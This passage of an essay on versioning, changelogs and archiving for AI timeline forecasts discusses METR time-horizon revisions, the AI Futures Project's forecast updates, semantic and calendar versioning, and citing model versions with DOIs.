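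The changelog should also record changes in judgement between releases. Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November, before the new model came out. The AI Futures Project later reconstructed his and Lifland's forecasts back to 2018 and gave a source for most of them.

Lifland's median forecast was about 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why he made either change, though he suggests some likely causes, such as faster progress than he had expected. Together, the two changes moved his forecast about 15 years earlier, a far larger shift than any revision in the table.

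To avoid such gaps, Keep a Changelog recommends an "Unreleased" section at the top of the file. Authors record each change as they make it, then date the section when they publish the release. A language model can draft entries from the edits to the code, but someone still has to decide which changes matter and check the wording. In a forecasting model, the edits may show only that one number has replaced another, so the forecaster has to supply the reason.

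## Separating new evidence from changed methods

A changelog can list every change between two releases without showing which one moved the forecast date. To find out, someone has to rerun the model with only some of the changes applied.

A forecast can change for three reasons. There may be new events, such as the release of a better AI system. Someone may have re-estimated the input data, giving last year's AI a different time horizon even though the AI itself is the same. Or the forecasters may have changed the model, including their judgment about an input that no data determine. All three can justify a new date, but only the first is evidence of what has happened in AI since the previous forecast.

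### Four runs instead of two

A group that revises its model usually publishes two results, one from the old model on the old data and one from the new model on the new data. Two more runs separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the new method. Running the old model on the new data shows how far the forecast would have moved if the model hadn't changed, while running the new model on the old data shows what the previous forecast would have been with today's method.

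The new data may mix new events with re-estimates of old ones. To separate the two, the modeller runs the old model on the new dataset, omitting AI systems released after the previous forecast. Any difference from the previously forecast date comes from the re-estimates. Adding the omitted systems back and rerunning the model then shows the effect of the new events.

In a Monte Carlo model, all the runs should use the same random seeds, or some of the difference between them will be sampling noise. The modeller should also compare calendar dates rather than waiting times. If three months pass and the time horizon grows exactly on trend, the wait gets three months shorter but the date stays the same. If the horizon doesn't grow at all, the date moves three months later because of the new evidence.

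### A worked example

In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time, D, from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. The one-line formula from the three-input model, written here as a date, shows how two such changes combine:

date = now + D × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose that the present horizon is 1 hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. This is a simplification and not the AI Futures Model, which lets AI speed up its own development. The formula gives these waits:

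| | Required horizon: 3 years | Required horizon: 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| D = 5.5 months | 69.0 months | 60.3 months |
| D = 4 months | 50.2 months | 43.9 months |

The two changes together shorten the wait by about 25 months, but the share due to each depends on their order. Lowering the requirement cuts the wait by 8.7 months (from 69.0 to 60.3) if done first, but by 6.3 months (from 50.2 to 43.9) if done second. The reduction differs because each doubling takes 5.5 months before D changes and 4 months after, while the lower requirement removes log₂(3), or 1.58, doublings in both cases.

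Neither order is more correct, so a fair method is to average their results. This gives 7.5 months for the requirement and 17.6 for D. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It works for any number of changes, and the shares always add up to the total change. Five changes have 120 possible orders, but the modeller needs only 32 runs, one for each combination of old and new settings. A dozen changes would need 4,096 runs, so sorting them into a few groups first is more practical.

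Sometimes one of the runs is impossible. In August 2026, the AI Futures Model gained a method based on coding uplift, but the older version could not take an uplift estimate as input. But Lifland and colleagues kept the time horizon method as an option on the model's website, so readers can still compare the old way of setting the requirement with the new ones. If only one order is possible, the authors can report the results for that order and state which one they used.

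The 17.6 months and the 7.5 months can't be neatly labelled "evidence" and "judgement", because Kokotajlo lowered the requirement in response to evidence, having been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project also included Opus 4.6 in the data for the doubling time, so the same system brought the forecast forward through both inputs. This isn't necessarily double counting, since Opus 4.6 may have impressed him in ways its measured horizon doesn't capture.

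The group also attributed the change in its doubling time to several causes. METR's re-estimated data had a faster trend, newly tested AI systems continued the fast trend of 2024 onwards, and the group had further analysed the existing data. It didn't publish how much each cause contributed, but METR's figures suggest that the first may have contributed most.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original measurements, TH1, with a new version, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an AI could exploit. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security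 Institute's Inspect.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models in the old dataset. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. Others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. These are some of the 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| AI model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
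| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so each change looks unremarkable by itself. But the early horizons went down and the recent ones went up, which made the trend steeper. The last column below puts each pair of doubling times into the worked example, with the three-year requirement:

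| Trend fitted to AI models from | TH1 | TH1.1 | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | None |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 14 months earlier |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 8 months earlier |

The unchanged figure in the first row is weak evidence that the long-run trend is stable, because METR had to carry over the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the old dataset. The starting year matters more than the dataset. Within TH1.1, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 brings the date forward by 17 months.

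If Kokotajlo had used the trend since 2023, the re-estimation would have cut his doubling time from 5.4 months to 4.3. That is three-quarters of his actual cut, and would account for about 13 of the 17.6 months in the example. This is only a guess at how he reached his numbers. The AI Futures Project summarised its reasons by writing that agentic coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months, but the re-estimation would have shortened the doubling time even if no company had released anything in those months.

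METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different thing. It considers the new tasks better overall despite this difference. For a forecaster, though, TH1.1 is partly a change of definition.

### Old and new tasks on old and new software

METR also tested how much of the change came from the switch to Inspect. It ran three AI models on both sets of tasks with both programs, which gives all four combinations, in minutes:

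| AI model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the horizon rises by 25 minutes from the first column to the last. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software then adds 3. If the software changes first, it removes 16 minutes and the tasks then add 41. Whether the new software appears to raise or lower the horizon therefore depends on the order. Averaged over the two orders, the tasks add 31.5 minutes and the software removes 6.5.

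METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes overall. That holds for o3, but the software seems to have contributed about as much as the tasks to the drop in GPT-4o's horizon. Random variation between test runs also affects the results. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, even though its scores didn't differ significantly. A small difference in scores can change the horizon substantially.

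This kind of comparison is possible only while the models are available. METR tested two older OpenAI models on the new tasks using only Vivaria, and OpenAI then withdrew the models, so nobody outside the company can now fill in the missing results.

### The March 2026 correction

Five weeks or so after TH1.1 appeared, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons from test scores. For each AI model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

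chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls. METR's program was supposed to choose the h and β that best fitted the scores, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow.

For example, suppose that an AI succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at 9.3 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.8, the curve is shallower and doesn't reach 50% until 11.5 hours. But the 80% horizon shortens from 2.3 hours to 2.0, because a shallower curve also falls below 80% sooner.

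METR found that the correction lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. In the one-line formula, a 20% shorter present horizon delays the date by about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months if D is 4 months. Lowering recent horizons more than earlier ones also flattens the trend, which delays the date further.

But the AI Futures Project states its requirement as an 80% horizon, and the correction generally raised 80% horizons, especially for earlier AI models. That puts today's AI closer to the requirement but makes past growth look slower, so without a rerun, a reader can't tell whether the forecast should move earlier or later.

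Since the penalty was a mistake, its removal belongs under "Fixed" in a changelog. Other choices in the same calculation are open to reasonable disagreement, and they matter most for the best AI models because few tasks are hard enough to test them. For Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours after the correction, METR tried several alternatives on the same test results:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five public RE-Bench tasks.
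- Other reasonable curves reduced it by up to 35%.
- Changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success reduced it to 9 hours.

In the last result, better scores surprisingly give a shorter horizon, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the standard curve and removing them makes it steeper. METR also found that giving all AI models the same slope predicted scores on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each. If METR adopted that method, recent horizons would change again without any new tests.

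### What moves the trend

The method of estimating human task times affects METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

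Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so an error changes the doubling time only if it affects early and late AI models differently. ErnestScribbler points to a possible error of this kind. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR's public data isn't enough to test this.

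Replacing the tasks had a much larger effect. The post-2023 doubling time fell by 21% between TH1 and TH1.1, which agrees with METR's view that task selection is the biggest source of uncertainty. For a forecaster, a new set of tasks is therefore a bigger concern than the exact curve.

Even with the tasks fixed, a steady trend in horizons may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the leading AI models crossed most of this range between 2023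 and early 2025. Horizons may therefore have grown quickly in that period partly because the longer tasks were hardly more difficult, which would make that growth a poor guide to future doublings.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

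Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months is faster than before depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. The original chart, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, so by that comparison progress is almost twice as fast. Both articles give about four months for that chart, which would make the new trend only slightly faster. The TH1.1 trend from 2024 onwards had a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, and by that comparison progress has slowed down. The three earlier figures cover different periods and two sets of tasks, so none of these comparisons alone shows whether AI progress has sped up or slowed down. Showing that would require horizons for the same AI models on the old and new tasks, like those METR published in January.

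### Keeping the program and filtering its runs

In November the AI Futures Project came close to running its old model on new evidence. Lifland and colleagues kept the program and its input ranges, then discarded the simulations that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup they had inferred from METR's report on Anthropic.

The three-input model, with its 27 combinations and median of 32 months, shows how filtering works. Suppose that eight months later, the time horizon has grown at least fourfold. This is possible with a doubling time of 3 or 4 months but not 8, so the nine combinations with an 8-month doubling time are removed. The median of the remaining 18 is 24 months from the original start date. The new evidence has made the forecast eight months earlier without any change to the program.

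The AI Futures Project focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The filtered simulations had a median of February 2027. Adding a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, made the dates later because it implied slower growth in the speedup than the first condition usually did.

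Filtering leaves few simulations when the evidence is very surprising. Here, fewer than 400 in every 10,000 would have survived, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. A more serious problem is that the survivors may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. If an equation is wrong, filtering selects unusual input values that compensate for the error. The group considered several explanations for the model's failure, including faulty equations, but reached no strong conclusion. Once the group has changed the model, it could run the new version on the August data to see how much of the surprise a better model could have avoided.

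### How economists handle revised data

Economists have had the same difficulty for decades, because governments revise their statistics. The first official estimate, in January 2009, was that US output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011 the official estimate was 8.9%. Anyone who tests a forecasting model on the later figure gives it information that no forecaster had at the time.

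To avoid this, economists keep data vintages, which are copies of a dataset as it stood on particular dates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains a large collection for the United States, with vintages going back to 1965. A researcher can use them to run a model on the numbers available when someone made a forecast, then rerun it on the revised numbers.

In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden used vintages to test estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. They compared estimates from the original data, from revised data cut off at the same date (the shortened dataset described earlier), and from the full revised series. Most of the error arose because it is hard to estimate a trend at the end of a series, before later data are available.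 Data revisions contributed less. Timeline models depend heavily on the latest doubling time, so they probably have the same weakness.

The closest parallel to METR's case is the Penn World Table, which economists use to compare output across countries after adjusting for differences in prices. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson, Papageorgiou and Subramanian, 2013) compared successive versions of the table. Between versions 6.1 and 6.2, a country's estimated average annual growth from 1970 to 1999 typically changed by about 1 percentage point, when the average growth rate was about 1.6%. The two versions used very similar national data and methods. Much of the difference arose because each version weighted countries' spending by prices from a different base year. The estimates varied most for small economies and for years far from the base year.

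The four economists then reran earlier studies of economic growth on other versions of the table, again using the old model with new data. Studies based on long-run averages mostly held up, but those that relied on annual figures were less robust. A timeline model that takes its doubling time from one or two recent years is more like the studies that relied on annual figures.

### Naming the data version

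Forecasters should therefore state the data version alongside the model version, and data producers should keep old versions available. METR does the latter well. Its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lets readers switch between TH1 and TH1.1, links to the raw data and analysis code, and includes a dated list of updates.

The labels are less reliable because METR kept the name TH1.1 after the March correction, so it covers two sets of estimates. The AI Futures Project's April update cites "version 1.1" without a date, so it is unclear whether the forecasters used the corrected numbers. An answer to a common question on METR's page gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the TH1 figure. The TH1.1 estimate from January was 3 hours 34 minutes. A label such as "TH1.1, downloaded on 10 March 2026" would remove the ambiguity,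 and including a copy of the file in the replication package would be better.

A forecast of a future measurement also has to specify which version of the measurement will be used to score it. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

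In May METR warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the TH1.1 tasks can't show whether the 24-hour prediction was right. The November tasks are long enough, and GPT-6 Astra's result on them, a working week, would be about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's range. But METR hadn't published those tasks when she made the prediction. A forecaster can plan for this by naming the current dataset and stating what happens if a new one replaces it. For example, the prediction might count only if METR tests at least five of the same AI models on both.

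## Choosing version numbers

A forecaster who names the data version also has to name the model version. Software developers mostly use either semantic versioning, where the number shows what kind of change they made, or calendar versioning, where it shows when they published the release. Readers can't tell from either kind of number whether a forecast has changed or whether it still refers to the same event.

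### Semantic versioning

A semantic version number has the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, as in 2.4.1, and describes changes to a program's public interface. The interface is whatever other people's programs rely on, such as the names of the program's commands. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), the specification for this system, requires developers to first declare what the interface includes. They then raise MAJOR if a change could break programs that use the interface, MINOR if they add a feature without breaking anything, and PATCH if they only fix bugs. The numbers after the raised one go back to zero, so the release after 2.4.1 could be 2.4.2, 2.5.0 or 3.0.0.

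This lets programmers decide in advance which updates to accept. For example, if a program needs a feature added in version 3.1.0 of a library, the programmer can allow any version of the library from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0.

Developers must never alter a version after releasing it. If it contains a mistake, they publish a corrected version under a new number and warn people about the old one. METR broke this rule when it kept the name TH1.1 for its corrected time horizons. Calling the corrected set TH1.1.1 would have distinguished it from the original.

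SemVer uses versions that start with 0 for early development, when anything may change at any time, and recommends moving to 1.0.0 once people depend on the software. Newspapers already quote AI forecasts, so modelers can't reasonably treat them as drafts, even if a model has several releases a year.

### Calendar versioning

A calendar version contains all or part of the release date. For example, version 26.04 of the operating system Ubuntu came out in April 2026. CalVer's *Calendar Versioning*, a guide to such schemes, recommends them for projects that have to respond to outside events. One such project is the time zone database that computers use. Its maintainers update it whenever governments change their clocks, and label each release with the year and a letter. New AI systems and test results similarly prompt many updates to timeline models.

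Date-based version numbers are designed not to show whether an update might break something. CalVer's reasoning is that developers have never agreed on what counts as a breaking change, so users need a changelog anyway. But Creative Commons (2022) gave up date-based versions partly because many people expect the first number to show how severe a change is. To them, going from 2026.12 to 2027.1 looks like a major change, even if the developers only corrected a typo. A full date such as 2027-01-15 is harder to misread in this way.

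### When a bug fix changes the results

Semantic versioning is awkward for scientific models because a new release can work with old files and still give different results. The developers of Hector, a simple climate model, call a release "backward compatible" if old input files, interfaces and output scripts still work, even if the results change. They warn users that outputs may change whenever the version number does.

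Their rules are easy to apply to the three-input timeline model:

| Type of change in Hector's rules | Number to raise | Equivalent in the three-input model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change that users can't see | None | Tidier code |
| Bug fix that changes results | PATCH | "One year of work" now means working hours, which moves the milestone eight months earlier |
| New output variable | MINOR | The program also reports the 90th percentile |
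| New parameter with a default value | MINOR | Users can make each doubling shorter than the last, but don't have to |
| New parameter that users must supply | MAJOR | The program won't run until users set the rate at which doublings shrink |
| New name or unit for a parameter or output | MAJOR | Time horizons are in minutes instead of hours |

Changing a model's input unit from hours to minutes raises MAJOR even though the forecast stays the same, while a correction that moves the forecast by eight months raises only PATCH. This makes sense for someone whose own program runs the model, since supplying hours when the model expects minutes would make every result wrong. Raising MAJOR for every change in results would also soon make the number nearly meaningless, because almost any edit to a scientific model changes some output slightly.

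Galacticus' *Versions and Releases* sets similar rules for a model of how galaxies form. The developers define the interface as the program's input and output files, and raise MAJOR when they make an incompatible change to the format or syntax of either. This definition is short and clear, but Hector's rules are safer for changes of units, which the Galacticus definition doesn't obviously cover. Such a change can make old scripts give wrong results even when the format stays the same.

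SemVer gives developers some room for judgement. For example, if a release accidentally changed how the interface behaves, restoring the intended behaviour is strictly a bug fix. But SemVer suggests that a MAJOR release may be best if the fix would drastically affect a large audience. By the same reasoning, the AI Futures Project could have raised the MAJOR number for the speedup correction that moved its old model's median by about nine months.

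### Models that number by results or by year

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comes close to basing a model's version numbers on its results. States use the agency's vehicle emissions model, MOVES, to plan how they will meet air quality standards. EPA's *MOVES5 Policy Guidance* (2024) distinguishes major releases such as MOVES5, minor revisions such as MOVES5.1 and patches such as MOVES5.0.1. The difference has legal consequences. The EPA planned a two-year grace period for MOVES5, after which new analyses of whether transport plans fit a state's air quality plan would have to use it. The existing guidance covers minor revisions.

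The naming rules don't mention results, but EPA's *MOVES3 Update Log* describes each later release of MOVES3 by its effect on emission rates. According to the log, the patches don't "substantially" change county-scale rates for the main pollutants from road vehicles, though it doesn't define "substantially". A patch can still greatly affect other results. MOVES3.0.3 fixed an error in calculating brake-wear particles, which in some cases substantially lowered the estimates for individual road projects. MOVES3.0.1 greatly increased the default traffic figures for Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, but the EPA noted that this wouldn't affect state and local regulatory work, which can't use those defaults.

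Anyone who bases a forecasting model's version numbers on its results has to decide in advance which results count. If only the date of the Automated Coder counted, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 change to how it treats training runs could qualify as a patch, even though it matters to everyone who uses the takeoff forecast.

DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the costs of climate change and of preventing it, has versions with names such as DICE-2013R, DICE-2016R2 and DICE-2023. The names give a year and sometimes a revision code, but they don't show how much the results changed. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes major changes to DICE-2023's carbon and climate modules and its discount rates, along with a major increase in the estimated social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. The year can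 also mislead, since the article on DICE-2023 came out in 2024.

Year names do make it easy to refer to old versions. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* examines how much DICE's results changed across versions from 1992 to 2017, because standard statistical tests don't work on such models. Researchers could study AI forecasts in the same way, but only if each version has its own name.

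### Three schemes for a forecast

A programmer who uses a timeline model wants to know whether an old input file will still run. Someone who reads the forecast wants to know whether this is the version a newspaper quoted, how old it is, whether the predicted date refers to the same event as last year's, and, if so, whether it has moved much.

Numbering by interface, as Hector's and Galacticus' developers do, answers the programmer's question. Dates show a forecast's age. To answer the remaining questions, a number would have to follow the results and their meaning, and the rules might be:

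- Raise MAJOR if the published figure no longer refers to the same thing, because the event, the assumptions or the type of figure has changed.
- Raise MINOR if the meaning is the same but any forecaster's median moves by at least three months, or the probability of arrival by a stated year moves by at least five percentage points.
- Raise PATCH for anything smaller.

These rules are illustrative, and MOVES is a partial precedent for them. Numbering versions by interface and numbering them by date are both established practices.

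The next table applies all three schemes to the AI Futures Model. The version numbers are hypothetical, and the release dates come from the AI Futures Project's list of posts. The medians are Lifland's for the Automated Coder.

| Release | Change in median | By interface | By results and meaning | By date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First release | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | 2025-12-31 |
| April 2026 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 | 1.0.1 | 1.1.0 | 2026-04-02 |
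| August 2026 | Mid-2030 → January 2030 | 1.1.0 | 2.0.0 | 2026-08-16 |

The April release moved the median by about a year and a half, but it would count only as a patch under semantic versioning, which is based on changes to the interface. The AI Futures Project listed only changes to data and estimates, so existing input files should have kept working. Even the patch label doesn't quite fit, because semantic versioning has no category for new data. If the estimates were in a separate file, the program's version number wouldn't need to change.

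In August the median moved by only about half a year. The release is minor if judged by its interface, because it added two optional ways of setting the requirement for the Automated Coder. This assumes that April's input files still run. If they don't, the release should be 2.0.0. The release is major if judged by its results and their meaning, because the forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who saw 1.1.0 become 2.0.0 would know not to treat the half-year shift as a simple change of mind.

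Numbering by interface is the easiest scheme to apply consistently, because developers can test whether old files still run. But as the April release shows, it doesn't help readers who have never run the model, and they include most people who quote a forecast.

Numbering by results gives readers the most information, but it is the hardest scheme to run. Modelers can't choose a number until they have rerun the model for every forecaster, and their thresholds have to be well above sampling noise. Small changes can also add up. If four releases in a row each move the median two months earlier, all four are patches, although the forecast has moved by eight months. To prevent this, modelers should compare each release with the last one that raised MAJOR or MINOR. The scheme also hides changes that offset each other, and programmers get no warning that their files will stop working.

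Using dates as version numbers requires no judgement, and readers can tell that a forecast from April is older than one from August. But a date doesn't show whether a new version corrects a typo or adds a milestone. It can also make the contents look more recent than they are. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted that some of the model's input data series had not changed since December, although Halstead had since raised his expectations for spending on AI.

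The AI Futures Project already names its releases by date, but not very clearly. The "Q1 2026" update appeared on 2 April, which is in the second quarter. The August update, which appeared in the third quarter, has "Q2.5" in its title and "Q2" in its text. Naming each release by its day of publication would be simpler.

A date is the best of the three for a forecast's public name, provided that something else marks a change of meaning. The payments company Stripe does something similar with the interface that other companies' programs use. In CalVer's example, `2024-09-30.acacia`, the plant name identifies one of the twice-yearly releases that can break existing programs. A forecasting group could use a letter instead of a plant name. The December and April forecasts would be A-2025-12-31 and A-2026-04-02, and the August one would be B-2026-08-16. Readers could compare dates freely within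 a series, but would know to check the changelog before comparing an A with a B. The program itself can still have a semantic version number, which its users need.

### Separate labels for code, data, inputs and forecasts

The parts of a forecast change at different times, so a single version number can't cover them all. The developers of Galacticus version its datasets separately and record the exact state of the data that goes with each release of the program, so that everyone who installs the release gets the same data. The program can also report the exact revision of its code, which helps people who use a copy built between releases.

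For Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, the labels might look like this:

| Part | Example label | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `1.1.0` | Someone edits the program |
| Data | `TH1.1-2026-08-10` | The group downloads new or corrected measurements |
| Inputs | `kokotajlo-2026-08-16` | Kokotajlo revises an estimate |
| Forecast | `B-2026-08-16-kokotajlo-model` | The group publishes a new result |

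The download date is made up, but the label for the inputs is close to what the group already uses. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) links to a saved forecast called `daniel-01-26-26`, and the August forecasts have names such as `eli-08-16-26`. Combining a name with a date is a good idea, but putting the year first would be better, because alphabetical order would currently place a January 2027 forecast by Kokotajlo before his August 2026 one.

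In a forecast's label, the forecaster's name matters as much as the date. On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three all-things-considered medians for the Automated Coder: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart, which is more than either man's median had changed between any two releases so far that year. All three used the same version of the program with different inputs, then made their own adjustments. Calling one forecast version 1.1 and another version 1.2 would wrongly imply that the second had replaced the first.

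Semantic versioning's notation for this is a plus sign followed by a label, as in `1.1.0+kokotajlo-2026-08-16`. Software ignores the label when it sorts versions, so Kokotajlo's and Lifland's copies count as the same version, which is right for the program. But if Kokotajlo revises his inputs, the new copy doesn't count as newer than the old one, and people would have to check the date themselves.

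The forecast label ends in "model" because each author publishes both the model's output and an adjusted forecast. In August, the model with Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Both figures have the same author, date and inputs, so a label without a word such as "model" or "final" could refer to either.

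The November 2026 update shows why the forecast needs its own label. The AI Futures Project filtered the existing model's simulations instead of changing the model, so the labels for the code and inputs would have stayed the same even though the forecast moved into 2027. The record should also include the filter, because nobody could reproduce the new dates from the old program without it.

Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published the November update quickly and that the modelling might contain errors. Semantic versioning marks unfinished releases with a hyphen and a label, so `1.2.0-beta` comes before `1.2.0`. EXCELLERAT's *Road and Scouts* says the developers of AVBP, a combustion simulator, use such labels for experimental variants. An industrial partner can use a variant with a name like `7.9.0-newmodel.1` before the next official release, but only if someone compares it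 with the current official version on the most similar test case. A forecasting group could likewise put "draft" in an urgent update's version label and publish the official model's result beside the new one.

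## Archiving and citing one version

A version number is useful only while readers can find the files it refers to. If a forecasting group releases version 1.1.0 and later deletes the code, a reader who finds that number in an old article can't check the code it refers to. To prevent this, developers mark the exact state of the code, put a copy in an archive they don't control, and tell people how to cite it.

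### From a tag to a deposit

Git, the program most developers use to track their code, gives every commit a unique 40-character identifier. Developers can attach a readable tag, such as `v1.1.0`, to the commit they release. GitHub can then turn the tag into a release with notes and a downloadable copy of the files.

A tag identifies the commit that produced the published results, but the repository's owner can move the tag or delete the repository. For this reason, *Software citation principles* (Smith, 2016) recommends citing a repository address and a commit only as a fallback. The principles come from a working group of FORCE11, an organisation concerned with how researchers publish their work. The group adds that a project may move to another version control system, where the old references stop working, and that the developers may not want people to cite a particular commit.

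Under the six principles, authors should cite software as they would a paper, credit everyone who contributed, use a unique identifier, make sure the identifier outlasts the software, help readers access the software, and specify the version. Researchers often do much less. In a sample of 90 biology articles that Smith describes, 31% of the 286 mentions of software gave only a name in the text. Another 37% cited a publication, which doesn't identify the version if the developers kept releasing new ones.

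The earth science journal Geoscientific Model Development enforces stricter rules. Its *Model code and data policy* requires authors to cite an archived copy of the exact code and data behind each paper. The archive must be likely to last for many years or decades and must prevent authors from removing their files on their own. Each version must have a persistent identifier, usually a DOI. GitHub and project websites don't qualify, though authors may link to them as well.

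Many of the journal's authors use Zenodo, a research archive hosted by CERN. *The publication of geoscientific model developments v1.2* (Ham, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2019) notes that Zenodo has guaranteed support for at least 20 years and can automatically archive every release on GitHub. The automatic copy contains only what is in the repository, so it would not include the Full Takeoff Model's online spreadsheet of inputs.

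Authors have to archive the code when they submit the paper, not when the journal accepts it. If the code changes during review, they archive the new version too, so that anyone can see which code the reviewers discussed. Some authors object that this leaves old, uncorrected code online permanently. Ham and colleagues reply that the paper can also link to the latest version, and that Zenodo displays a notice when a newer one exists. Keeping a faulty version of a forecasting model also lets others check how much an error changed the forecast. Without the April 2025 program, for example, nobody could check the claim that its speedup bug had moved the median by about nine months.

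Geoscientific Model Development's *Manuscript types* also requires the title of a paper on the development of a single model to include the model's name and version number. The AI Futures Project's title "Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update" includes neither, so someone who sees it in a reference list can't tell which program produced the forecast.

### A DOI for one version or for all of them

A DOI is a permanent name that leads to a web page's current address. If an archive reorganises its website, it updates the address linked to the DOI so that old citations still work. The page describes the software and links to the files. The FORCE11 group wants that description to remain available even if the software disappears.

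Zenodo registers two DOIs when someone first publishes an upload, as *What is DOI versioning?* explains. One identifies that version only. The other, the concept DOI, represents every version, and it stays the same when later versions get DOIs of their own. Zenodo gives this example:

| Software | DOI |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 10.5281/zenodo.60943 |
| Version 1.1 | 10.5281/zenodo.800648 |
| All versions | 10.5281/zenodo.705645 |

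Zenodo leaves the version number out of the DOI because a DOI must never change and a version number might. Readers can't tell from a DOI which version it refers to, or whether it refers to all of them, so a citation should also give the version number.

The concept DOI currently takes readers to the latest version. OpenAIRE, a European open science organisation, acknowledges that this isn't fully correct and expects a separate page for all versions in future. It recommends the version DOI for normal citations, which matters for a model that changes several times a year. If an article cited a December 2025 forecast by its concept DOI, a reader in September 2026 would reach the August release and find a different predicted date.

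The Parallel Ice Sheet Model (PISM) has separate DOIs for nine recent releases, seven of them patches to version 2.0, and one DOI for the project as a whole. Its developers advise researchers who ran the model, or used its output from an earlier study, to cite the specific version, and those who discuss it more broadly to cite the project. They also ask people to cite one or both of two papers that describe the model, since citing the code's DOI doesn't credit the science behind it.

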